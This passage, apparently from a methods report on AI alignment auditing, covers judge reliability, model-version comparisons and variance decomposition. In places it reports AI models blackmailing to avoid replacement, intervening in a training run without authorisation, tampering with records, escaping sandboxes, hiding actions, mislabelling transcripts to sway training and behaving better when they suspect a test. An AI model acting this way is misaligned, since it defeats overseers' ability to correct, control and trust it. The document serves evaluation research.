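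Judges can be far more consistent on simpler questions. Shergadwala (2026, *The Stability Trap*) had four models judge whether 320 computer-written texts for human resources departments followed their instructions. Each judge answered the same yes-or-no questions about each text 90 times at temperature 0, and on average more than 99% of the repeated verdicts agreed.

The judges' reasons were much less stable. For one question, the judges had to decide whether a text stayed within 200 words. Their verdict hardly ever changed, but they cited different word counts, such as 185 or 192, and the most common count appeared in only about 19% of readings. At most one of those counts can be right, so the steady verdict did not depend on a reliable count.

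Varying reasons are less worrying for questions of tone, since two different phrases can both show that a text is motivational. Shergadwala's judges were older models that answered narrow questions about short texts, and their 99% agreement isn't comparable with a correlation between scores on a 10-point scale. Still, the result suggests a useful check. Petri's judge cites numbered messages for its scores, so a tester who re-scores a finding can see whether it cites the same ones each time. If the clinic transcript gets an 8 every time but the judge cites the deletion in one reading and the final report in the next, the score is stable but it isn't clear what the finding is.

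A judge can also be consistently biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models on choosing the better of two answers. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost always repeated their verdicts (reliability of at least 0.95, where 1 is perfect), but both favoured answers because of their position. Every pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have picked each position half the time, but Qwen picked one position about 69% of the time. Petri's judge reads a single transcript, so it can't have this bias, but other biases could be just as stable.

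A judge can also score consistently because it misses changes that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) compares how well judges ignore irrelevant changes to a text with how well they respond to changes in the text's claims. Judges that scored 0.945 on the first measure scored only 0.319 on the second. In an audit, a judge like this might give the clinic transcript an 8 whether or not the manager had explicitly allowed the deletion. It would look very reliable if the tester only re-scored the original transcript.

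Adding judges doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. Three judges that all overlook the manager's permission, for example, will agree perfectly. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that shared errors can raise a reliability coefficient such as alpha, so the judges with the highest alpha may not be the most accurate.

Suppose a target misbehaves in 5% of runs, and a judge flags 90% of the bad runs but also 10% of the harmless ones. It will flag 14% of all runs (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), and about two thirds of those flags will be false. Repeating the audit with the same judge will give about 14% again. If the tester then switches to a judge that still flags 90% of bad runs but only 2% of harmless ones, the figure will drop to 6.4%, and the target will seem to misbehave less than half as often as before.

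Finding such errors requires comparing the judge's verdicts with an outside standard, usually careful human reading. Ahlqvist and colleagues labelled 65 transcripts by hand to choose a judge for detecting whether a target says it is being tested. Petri's default judge scores all its dimensions in one call. A judge that scored only this dimension matched the human labels better, so they used it for the rest of the study. Because all 65 transcripts had already been flagged for this behaviour, the comparison is better at exposing false alarms than cases the original flagging missed.

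## When the target model is updated

An audit finding describes one snapshot of the target model, and developers replace snapshots often, so a reader of the report may already be using a successor. To tell whether the finding still applies, they need to know what has changed and whether anyone has repeated the test in a way that allows a comparison.

### What can change

An update is easiest to notice when the model gets a new name, such as Claude Opus 4.7 after Opus 4.6. A developer can also switch an existing name to new weights. Audits before and after that switch test different models, but a tester who recorded only the product name may attribute different findings to sampling.

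The weights can also stay the same while the system around them changes. Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, share an underlying model, but Fable has stricter filters. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when those filters block a request, Opus 4.8 answers it if the topic is cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers it if the topic is biology. An audit that probes Fable on these topics can therefore produce a transcript partly written by another model. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, so the share of answers from other models also differs between versions.

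Audit findings can also depend on the default system prompt. The system card (the safety report released with a new model) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes issues that Anthropic largely dealt with by updating the system prompt on claude.ai. Anyone who uses the same weights without that prompt may still encounter them. Conversely, a finding about the bare model may not apply to the product. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production.

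Even a limit on reasoning length can change a result. In the experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which models labelled transcripts of a Claude model refusing an instruction, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 50.0% of calls with a budget of 10,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens, it did so in 74.4%, because the smaller budget had cut some calls off before the model reached its answer. A tester who raised the limit between two audits would have seen the rate of wrong labels rise by 24 points with no change in the weights.

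### Detecting a change behind the same name

A tester who suspects a silent update can resend an earlier prompt and compare the outputs. Outputs usually differ even without an update, so the tester needs to check whether they differ by more than sampling noise. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes a test for this that needs no access to the weights.

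The tester draws k outputs from each model. An embedding model converts each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar the outputs are. The collection P₀ contains the similarities between the old model's outputs, and P₁ contains the similarities between each old output and each new one. If the models behave alike, the two collections should look alike.

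Rauba and colleagues measure the gap between them with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P₀, P₁) = ½ KL(P₀‖M) + ½ KL(P₁‖M), where M = ½(P₀ + P₁).

KL(P‖M) is the average of log(P(x)/M(x)) over values x drawn from P. It is zero when the two collections have the same distribution and grows as their distributions become more different.

To estimate how large a divergence chance alone would produce, the tester pools all 2k outputs, splits them at random into two groups of k and recalculates the divergence. If c of B such shuffles give a divergence at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + B). With 999 shuffles, 12 of which do so, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 1.3%. The tester has to shuffle the outputs rather than the similarities, because similarities that share an output are correlated.

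In one case study, Rauba and colleagues compared eight models with GPT-4 on a fixed prompt. Only Llama 3.1 8B and SmolLM-135M gave significantly different responses. GPT-2 did not, even though it is far older and weaker than GPT-4, so the test must have had too few samples or a similarity measure that missed the difference. Rauba and colleagues warn that a non-significant result means only that the chosen measure detected no shift in meaning.

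The two significant results are not strong either. Rauba and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02 for each on a conference poster. The Bonferroni correction, which they recommend for testing many changes at once, divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. With eight comparisons, the threshold would be about 0.006, and neither result would be significant.

For an audit, the method works better as an alarm than as a test of a finding. "I've deleted the older entry" and "I've kept the older entry" may have similar embeddings, although only one of them describes the flagged behaviour. A friendlier writing style could also trigger the alarm when the behaviour hasn't changed. After an alarm, the tester should repeat the test for the original finding and compare how often the behaviour appears. Shuffling yes-or-no verdicts instead of texts for this comparison amounts to Fisher's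 exact test.

### Replaying the old conversation or auditing again

To compare versions on a particular finding, the tester can freeze the old conversation before the decisive step, as for resampling, and draw the next outputs from the new model. In the clinic example, the old target deleted a record in 11 of 20 draws after seeing the search results. Suppose the new one does so in 3 of 20. If both versions had the same rate, a gap at least this large would arise about 2% of the time. Both versions received the same input, so differences in the auditor or the scenario can't explain the gap.

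However, the old model wrote the assistant's side of that conversation. Perhaps it had promised the manager a clean list by closing time. The new model might never make such a promise, but in the replay it has to continue as if it had. The result measures what the new model does after the old model's bad start, but not how often the new model would start that way itself.

Whether Claude Mythos Preview seemed better or worse than earlier models depended on the material it was given to continue. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that when a course of action already contained small steps to compromise safety research, the model continued them more often than earlier models did. In replayed coding sessions, however, it was less destructive than Opus 4.6 in both prefilled conditions that hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises.

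A re-audit doesn't reuse the old target's replies, because the auditor responds to whatever the new target does. But the auditor may create an easier or harder situation, so the comparison needs more runs to average out the difference. It also needs the same auditor and judge for both versions. If the developer has updated those models as well, the tester has to rerun the old target with the new auditor, which is impossible once the developer has withdrawn the old target.

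The replay and the re-audits can disagree. If the behaviour becomes rare in the replay but stays common in re-audits, the new model probably behaves better at that step, but the auditor has found another route to the same behaviour. If it stays common in the replay but becomes rare in re-audits, the new model may be just as likely to misbehave at that step but no longer reach it during audits. A user whose conversation does reach that step would then still face the old problem.

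### Four versions of Claude Opus

Lynch and colleagues ran their pipeline scenario, in which the target can interfere with a training run it objects to, 20 times on each of four successive versions of Claude Opus. A run counts here if the model placed a hold or changed files without authorisation but told the team. The table also shows how many times each version tampered with company records in runs of the fraud scenario.

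| Version | Unauthorised interventions | 95% Wilson interval | Record tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 | 22% to 61% | 2 of 20 |
| Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 43% to 82% | 8 of 20 |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3% to 30% | 3 of 20 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 11% to 47% | 1 of 20 |

If all four versions had the same intervention rate, counts this uneven would arise about 0.2% of the time under a chi-squared test, so at least one version probably differs from the rest. Fisher's exact test shows which pairs differ.

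| Comparison | Intervention rates | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 65% and 10% | 0.0008 |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.8 | 65% and 25% | 0.02 |
| Opus 4.5 and 4.7 | 40% and 10% | 0.06 |
| Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 40% and 65% | 0.20 |
| Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 10% and 25% | 0.41 |
| Opus 4.5 and 4.8 | 40% and 25% | 0.50 |

With six comparisons, the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.008, and only the drop from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 is significant at that level. The apparent rise from 4.7 to 4.8 and the apparent improvement from the oldest version to the newest could easily be noise.

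More runs would help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% level, a tester needs roughly

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1−p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs per version, where p̄ is the average of the two rates. For 25% and 10%, this comes to about 100. With 20 runs per version, the chance of detecting the same difference is less than one in four.

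More runs wouldn't remove the bias from tuning, since Lynch and colleagues fitted the scenario partly to Opus 4.5. A lower rate in a later version could mean only that the scenario fits that version less well. This bias matters most when comparing 4.5 with 4.7. It matters less for the drop from 4.6 to 4.7, since neither was a main target of the tuning, though 4.6 may resemble 4.5 more closely than 4.7 does.

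Lynch and colleagues describe Grok 4.3's 3 interventions in 20 runs as the lowest rate overall, which is inconsistent with the 2 they report for Opus 4.7. The difference is trivial, and anyone who wants to rely on the Opus 4.7 count can check it in the public transcripts.

Broad assessments showed little sign of these changes. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6's overall rate of misaligned behaviour was about as low as Opus 4.5's. It observed more "overly agentic" behaviour when the model operated a computer, which would fit the high counts in both scenarios. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* describes that model's safety profile as similar to Opus 4.6's, yet interventions in the pipeline scenario fell from 13 to 2. The test therefore needs to be repeated on a new version even when the overall score is steady.

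### What happened to the blackmail finding

The 2025 blackmail scenario has the longest history of any such finding. In the version where the target faced both replacement and a goal conflict, Anthropic measured blackmail rates of 51% for Claude Opus 3 and 96% for Claude Opus 4. The rates for the smaller Sonnet models were 87% for Sonnet 3.6, 65% for Sonnet 3.7 and 79% for Sonnet 4, so newer models did not reliably blackmail less often.

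Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on this evaluation, meaning no blackmail. The 22-model study of system prompts, which didn't come from Anthropic, found blackmail in at most 1% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sampling noise can't explain the fall from 96%, because a model with no blackmail in just 100 runs probably has a true rate below 4%.

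One possible cause is that Anthropic trained the models on scenarios like the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) confirms this for two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. It also reports experiments with Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training the model on responses in which it declined to misbehave, using thousands of generated dilemmas similar to the tests, reduced the rate only to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

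But training on these near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The released Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern. It had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved much more than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The disappearance of blackmail in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 is therefore weak evidence of a general improvement. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere.

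The case for a general improvement is stronger from Opus 4.5 onwards, because Anthropic didn't train the later models on these near-copies. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the rate in Sonnet 4 to about 1% with a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. This took 3 million tokens, whereas the near-copies took about 85 million to reach the same rate. The model trained on advice also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment. In other experiments, documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about well-behaved AI systems, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

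This doesn't fully rule out familiarity with the test. Kutasov and colleagues chose Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 for their experiments partly because Anthropic had pretrained both before it published the scenario, so neither could have read about it. Models pretrained later may have seen many descriptions of an AI that blackmails an executive called Kyle, along with commentary explaining that it was a test.

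The remaining explanation is that newer models recognise the test and behave well because of it. In the 2025 study, Anthropic asked Claude to judge, before acting, whether it was in a test. Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. Recognition has since become more common. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic considers their behaviour in real use harder to predict as a result.

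Counting such remarks probably misses some cases. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates test recognition, because monitoring a model's written reasoning can't catch thoughts the model doesn't write down. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also suppress its representation of being tested and check whether the misbehaviour returns. Natural 20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* quotes a review of the Opus 4.7 system card that lists "elevated evaluation awareness" and a finding from such a suppression experiment among the concerns that drew the most internal attention.

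A tester without that access can edit a transcript and replay it. Anthropic did this after Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a cybersecurity exercise while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but still took offensive actions, so its belief that it was in a simulation doesn't seem to explain the attacks. Adding evidence to the blackmail scenario that the company is real could similarly show whether the newer models' good behaviour depends on suspecting that the scenario is fake.

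General improvement probably accounts for much of the change since Opus 4.5, because it is the only one of the three explanations that predicts better results on unrelated audits. It is unknown how much recognition adds. The improvement is also incomplete, since in scenarios written after the blackmail study, Opus 4.6 overrode its team in 13 of 20 runs and Claude Mythos Preview knowingly mislabelled transcripts to influence training. Kutasov and colleagues caution that the 0% result for Opus 4.5 on their current tests does not guarantee the same result elsewhere.

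The same uncertainty affects a more recent success. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that most of the tasks required them to escape. The share of tasks in which a model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. With so many tasks, these drops are far too large to be noise, though the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, which had a rate of 3.3%, could be. But Mythos 5.2 is one of the two models that most often suspect a test, so the figures alone can't show how much of the drop would carry over to real use.

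### Findings from snapshots that were never released

Developers start testing a model during training, so a behaviour in a system card may come from a snapshot that no customer will use. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reproduces a passage in which Anthropic describes the model taking reckless measures to complete difficult tasks. In rare cases "with earlier versions of the model", it also seemed to hide what it had done.

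IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that nearly all the severe incidents occurred with earlier internal versions of Mythos. Anthropic describes the final model as "greatly improved" but adds that reckless and deceptive behaviours "do not appear to be completely absent". According to hugobowne's summary, the final model failed 0.8% of the time on a test of destructive actions in production systems, compared with 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic's behavioural audit found no undisclosed destructive actions in the final model, though it had found several in earlier versions.

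A finding from an earlier snapshot shows that the training process can produce the behaviour. It doesn't give a rate for the released model, and later training may have removed the behaviour or only made it rarer. Checking this means repeating the test on the released snapshot, which takes many runs if the behaviour is rare. If an earlier version hid its actions in one session out of 1,000 and the released model does so at the same rate, a tester would need about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A few hundred clean sessions would be weak evidence that the problem had gone away.

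Outside testers may also receive a snapshot that differs from the released model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi points out that this version was stronger at AI research and development than the released model. METR's results could therefore overstate what the released model can do, and any misbehaviour METR found would need to be rechecked on the released model.

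Even a developer can attribute a result to the wrong model. In a revision of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic corrected an item that "actually came from Claude Opus 4.6". Storing a snapshot identifier with every transcript makes such mistakes easier to catch and lets later testers check whether a finding concerns the model they are using.

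## Separating the sources of variation

When a finding recurs in only three of ten re-audits, a tester can learn why by planning the repeats so that the effects of paraphrase, sampling seed and model version can be separated. The tester can then split the total variance into variance components, one for each source. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Statisticians prefer it to its square root, the standard deviation, because the variances of independent sources add up to the total.

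### Wording and sampling

Suppose the tester can draw on many acceptable rewordings of the clinic manager's request. Each wording w has a deletion rate p_w, the long-run share of runs in which the target deletes a record. Across wordings, these rates have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

A run scores 1 if the target deletes a record and 0 if it doesn't. For a given wording, the variance of that score is p_w(1 − p_w). If the tester picks a wording at random and runs it once, the total variance is

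Var(score) = Var(p_w) + E[p_w(1 − p_w)],

where E means the average over wordings. The variance between wordings is 0.2², or 0.04. A yes-or-no score with a mean of 0.4 always has a total variance of 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, which leaves 0.20 for the average variance within a wording. Sampling therefore accounts for five sixths of the variance in single runs.

With W wordings and n runs of each, the average score has a variance of 0.04/W + 0.20/(Wn), and its standard error is the square root of that. The table shows three ways to divide 100 runs among wordings.

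| Design | Variance from wording | Variance from sampling | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 runs | 0.0400 | 0.0020 | 0.205 |
| 20 wordings, 5 runs each | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.063 |
| 100 wordings, 1 run each | 0.0004 | 0.0020 | 0.049 |

Running the same wording more times reduces only the sampling error. If a tester runs one wording 100 times, the Wilson interval will extend about 10 percentage points either way. That margin is correct for that wording, but the average over all wordings could easily be 20 points away.

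Running 100 wordings once each gives the most precise average, but it can't separate the two components. As with Bloom's elicitation rate, 40 deletions in 100 runs could come from 40 wordings that always lead to a deletion or from all 100 wordings sometimes leading to one. In the first case, a developer could look for what the 40 wordings have in common.

Running each wording five times lets the tester separate variation due to wording from sampling error. The observed rates of the 20 wordings will have a variance of about 0.08 (0.04 + 0.20/5), because each rate contains some sampling error. The tester can estimate the variance between runs of the same wording (0.20), divide it by five and subtract the result from 0.08, which leaves 0.04 for wording.

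Repeated runs measure noise only if the model generates a new response each time. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a panel of judge models scored every answer three times, because noise can't be measured from single runs. At first, the software relaying the requests returned a stored copy for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

Lowering the temperature isn't a good way to remove the sampling term either. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the same decomposition for fixed benchmarks, with questions in place of wordings, and gives an example with true-or-false questions that a model answers in one token. If the model's success rates on the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their variance is 1/12. At temperature 0, every rate above one half becomes 1 and every rate below it becomes 0, so the variance between questions triples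 to 1/4. In an audit run at temperature 0, a rewording that lowers the chance of a deletion from 55% to 45% could seem to stop the deletions completely.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation is the share of total variance that lies between groups. In the example, the groups are wordings, and the share is 0.04/0.24, or 0.17. This is also the correlation between two runs of the same wording. It would be 0 if wording made no difference and 1 if each wording gave the same result every time.

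The design effect shows how much this correlation costs. It divides the actual variance of the average by the variance that the same number of independent runs would give:

(0.04/W + 0.20/(Wn)) / (0.24/(Wn)) = (0.04n + 0.20)/0.24 = 1 + (n − 1) × 0.17.

Running one wording 100 times gives a design effect of 17.5 (using the unrounded correlation of 1/6), so the 100 runs are only as informative as about six runs that each use a different wording. Running 20 wordings five times each gives a design effect of 1.67, so the 100 runs are as informative as 60 such runs.

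In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured intraclass correlations on fixed benchmarks, with questions as the groups. They ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, which requires tool use and multi-step reasoning. On the hardest level, GPT-4o was right 6.6% of the time with an intraclass correlation of 0.304, while GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time with one of 0.629. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more capable.

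The intraclass correlation is a ratio, so it does not show how large each source of variance is. Of the total variance, p(1 − p), repeating the same question contributes about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5. GPT-5's results varied more from trial to trial, but its correlation was higher because its success rate also differed much more between questions. Similarly, a target that almost never misbehaves can have a low intraclass correlation even though its behaviour hardly varies.

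Small numbers of repeats also distort the estimate. In their main text, Mustahsan and colleagues calculate the variance between questions directly from the question averages, without subtracting the sampling error. This matters little with 64 trials. With the five runs per wording in the clinic example, it would give a variance between wordings of 0.08 instead of 0.04, and an intraclass correlation of 0.29 instead of 0.17. Their estimates settled after 8 to 16 trials per question on structured tasks but needed at least 32 on complex reasoning.

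### Adding the scenario, the auditor and the judge

A full audit has more sources of variation, and the tester has to decide how to combine them. Two factors are crossed if every level of one occurs with every level of the other. Judges are easy to cross with transcripts because they can all read the same ones, as the five judges did at Petri's launch. But wordings are nested in scenarios, meaning that each wording occurs in only one scenario. For example, "Clear out the double entries" belongs to the clinic scenario and would make no sense in the one about a manic episode.

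Ahlqvist and colleagues nested wordings within scenarios in their audits of coding agents. They had 12 suitable seed instructions and added one rephrased version of each so that the results would depend less on the exact text. A second wording per scenario helps to average out the effect of wording, but it gives only a rough estimate of how large that effect is.

Crossing two factors lets the tester detect interactions, which are effects of a combination that the factors' separate effects don't explain. A judge that scores every transcript two points too high has a main effect, while one that is strict about deleted records and lenient about flattery interacts with the scenario.

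With S scenarios, W wordings of each, A auditors, J judges and n runs of every combination, the variance of the overall average is

σ²(scenario)/S + σ²(wording)/(SW) + σ²(auditor)/A + σ²(judge)/J + σ²(scenario×auditor)/(SA) + σ²(scenario×judge)/(SJ) + σ²(auditor×judge)/(AJ) + σ²(sampling)/(SWAn),

plus higher interactions and the judges' own inconsistency, which follow the same rule. Each component shrinks only with the number of different levels, or combinations of levels, over which the tester averages it.

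In the clinic example, suppose the judges also differ in strictness, and the share of runs they flag has a standard deviation of 0.1 across judges. This adds a variance component of 0.01. With a single judge, the standard error for 100 wordings run once rises from 0.049 to 0.11, and even 10,000 wordings would only reduce it to 0.10. Having three judges read the original 100 transcripts would reduce it to about 0.075.

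Petri's launch audits can show whether an auditor or a judge has a main effect. But without repeats, they can't separate the interaction of scenario, target and auditor from sampling variation.

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, ran repeated audits with SimpleAudit, a tool in which an auditor questions a target about fixed scenarios and a judge rates how serious any failure is. The targets were three sizes of the model Qwen3.5, each in its ordinary form and in a version with its refusals removed. They ran each combination of target, auditor and judge ten times on the same eight Norwegian scenarios.

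Gautam and colleagues report partial η² (eta squared), which divides the variation due to one factor by that variation plus the unexplained variation. It was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. Each figure excludes the variation due to the other factors, so the three need not sum to 1. In a balanced design, they would correspond to about 39%, 14% and 12% of the total variation, with a little over a third unexplained. When GPT-5 was added as an auditor and judge, the auditor's figure rose to 0.39 and the judge's fell to 0.18.

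The target therefore mattered most, as it should in a safety test. However, the targets in this study were very different from one another, whereas successive versions of one model are usually more alike. When Anand restricted a fixed-benchmark analysis to ten current frontier models, differences between models and their prompt set-ups accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance on three of the four sets of questions. Gautam and colleagues also kept the scenarios fixed because they lacked the budget for enough runs to vary them, so they did not estimate how much variance came from scenario or wording.

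Their conclusion that scores settle within about one point on a 100-point scale after ten runs is too optimistic. For the ordinary targets, a single run was on average 8.3 points from the average of all ten, while the average of nine runs was 0.9 points from it. But the nine runs are part of the ten, so leaving out one run moves the average by one ninth of that run's distance from it. Since 8.3/9 is 0.9, any set of scores would show the same drop. If the scores follow a bell curve with the spread of these single runs, a ten-run average will typically be about 3 points from the long-run average.

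### Evidence from fixed tests

Two studies outside the field of auditing measured some of the same components of variation. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) gave four models 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the nonprofit MLCommons, and collected 141 usable answers. Three judge models then labelled every answer safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the judge's instructions and eight repeats.

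| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between judges | 43.8% |
| Differences between answers within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Interaction of answer and judge | 16.7% |
| Interaction of judge and instruction wording | 12.4% |
| Instruction wording alone | under 0.5% |

These are shares of the variance of the benchmark's average, not of a single verdict. Averaging over 141 answers reduced the effects of individual answers and repeats, but there were only three judges to average over. Only the judge's instructions were reworded, while the target's answers stayed fixed, so the low share for wording doesn't show that rewording a target's prompt is harmless.

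The components still help with planning. Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings of their instructions, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judge calls. Using all five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5% and require 120 times the original number of calls.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, separated the effect of prompt wording from that of sampling. They asked 12 models ten questions from international values surveys, such as how important God is and whether abortion is justifiable. They asked each question ten times with the same prompt to measure the spread from sampling seeds. They then measured the spread from prompts using 30 system prompts that combined three tones with ten ways of describing the respondent.

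They then added the two standard deviations and divided the sum by the standard deviation of the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that noise exceeds the differences between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 model-question pairs with valid data, and its median was 0.87.

The method overstates the noise because it adds standard deviations, when only the variances of independent sources add. If each of the two sources had a standard deviation of 0.6 times the spread between models, Nguyen and Ahmad's ratio would be 1.2, while the correct ratio would be √(0.6² + 0.6²), or about 0.85. They acknowledge that their sum is an upper bound, so some of the 49 pairs would probably pass under the usual formula.

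Nguyen and Ahmad also don't fully separate seed variation from prompt variation. They queried the commercial models at their default temperature, so the spread between prompts can include sampling noise, which the ratio then counts twice. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, their set-up made the seed spread zero on every question. For the open models, they measured the seed spread at temperature 1 but the prompt spread at temperature 0, which can make sampling variance look like variance from wording, as in Miller's example.

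On the question about homosexuality, most models gave steady answers, and the median ratio was only 0.57. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 25 of the other 29 prompts differently from the standard prompt, a result that doesn't depend on the ratio. A wording component averaged over many models can therefore misrepresent an individual model.

### Comparing two model versions

Wording is a random factor, while model version is a fixed one. A tester uses 20 wordings as a sample of all the ways people might phrase a request. When they compare Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7, they want to estimate the difference between those two models, not the variance across a larger population of versions.

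That estimate depends mainly on the interaction between version and wording. In this example, an update leaves the average rate unchanged:

| Wording | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| "Tidy up the duplicate entries" | 60% | 20% |
| "Clear out the double entries" | 20% | 60% |
| Average | 40% | 40% |

A tester who repeated only the original request would report that deletions had fallen by two thirds, and more runs would make that conclusion look more certain.

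Suppose both versions have the variance components of the worked example, and let r be the correlation between their rates across wordings. If the tester uses the same W wordings for both versions and runs each n times per version, the difference between the averages has a variance of

2 × 0.04 × (1 − r)/W + 2 × 0.20/(Wn).

| Correlation r | Standard error with 1 wording, 100 runs per version | With 20 wordings, 5 runs each per version |
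|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.077 |
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.089 |

If an update shifts the deletion rate by the same amount for every wording, the correlation r between the two versions' rates is 1 and a single wording is enough. The more the wordings that lead to deletions differ between versions, the more wordings the tester needs. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular benchmarks. The correlation between two versions across reworded audit prompts could be quite different.

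Using the same wordings for both versions removes any wording effect that the versions share. Similarly, a judge that is equally strict with both versions doesn't affect the difference between them. Gautam and colleagues argue that this removes much of the judge's influence in SimpleAudit but not the auditor's, because different auditors change how far apart the targets appear. They didn't measure how much of the judge's effect remains, but it consists of the interaction between judge and target, such as GPT-5's leniency towards OpenAI's models at Petri's launch.

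Anand shows how much this interaction can limit fixed benchmarks. Nine judges scored answers from 42 combinations of model and prompt on a scale from 0 to 5. Anand calculated what share of the variance in average scores reflected real differences between these combinations. On questions from MT-Bench, a test of chat answers, this share could not exceed 0.60 with a single judge, however many questions it scored. With only the six current-generation judges, the limit was 0.80.

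The limit rose to 0.99 when the judges compared two answers side by side instead of scoring each alone. Petri's judge scores one transcript at a time, so it resembles the weaker method, although scores for long audit transcripts may behave differently. Side-by-side judging was also biased toward the answer shown first, which won 8.6 percentage points more often.

### Clustered errors and hierarchical models

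A tester who only wants an honest margin of error doesn't have to estimate every component. They can use a clustered standard error, which allows for similar results within a group. Leaving aside a small correction, Miller's formula amounts to

SE = √(Σ_c (Σ_i (s_ic − s̄))²) / N,

where s_ic is the score of run i in cluster c, s̄ is the overall average and N is the total number of runs. The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. If the runs in a cluster tend to miss the average in the same direction, their deviations build up, and otherwise they largely cancel out. For 20 wordings run five times each, it gives about 0.063, while treating the 100 runs as independent gives 0.049.

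The difference can be much larger in practice. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points when accounting for clustering and 0.44 when ignoring it.

Anthropic recommends clustering on the unit of randomisation, meaning whatever the tester drew independently. If a tester draws ten scenarios and writes five wordings of each, the clusters are the ten scenarios, not the 50 wordings. For the computer-use cases that Jones and colleagues reran, the natural cluster is the task.

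A hierarchical model estimates a rate for each wording and the spread between wordings. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes such a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Its models add the effects of factors such as the target and the task on the logit scale, log(p/(1 − p)), which keeps every predicted rate between 0 and 1. The models are Bayesian, so the analyst states in advance how plausible different values are (the prior) and then updates this using the data.

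The main advantage is partial pooling, in which each wording's estimate also uses data from the other wordings. In a simplified version, the prior for a new wording is a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 3, which has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, like the rates in the worked example. This prior has the same effect as adding five earlier runs with two hits to the new wording's data.

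| New result | Observed rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 2/10 = 20% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 7/10 = 70% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% | 52/55 = 95% |

Pooling pulls extreme results from small samples towards the average and barely changes well-supported ones. It also reduces the winner's curse, provided the tester includes the wordings and scenarios that produced no flags.

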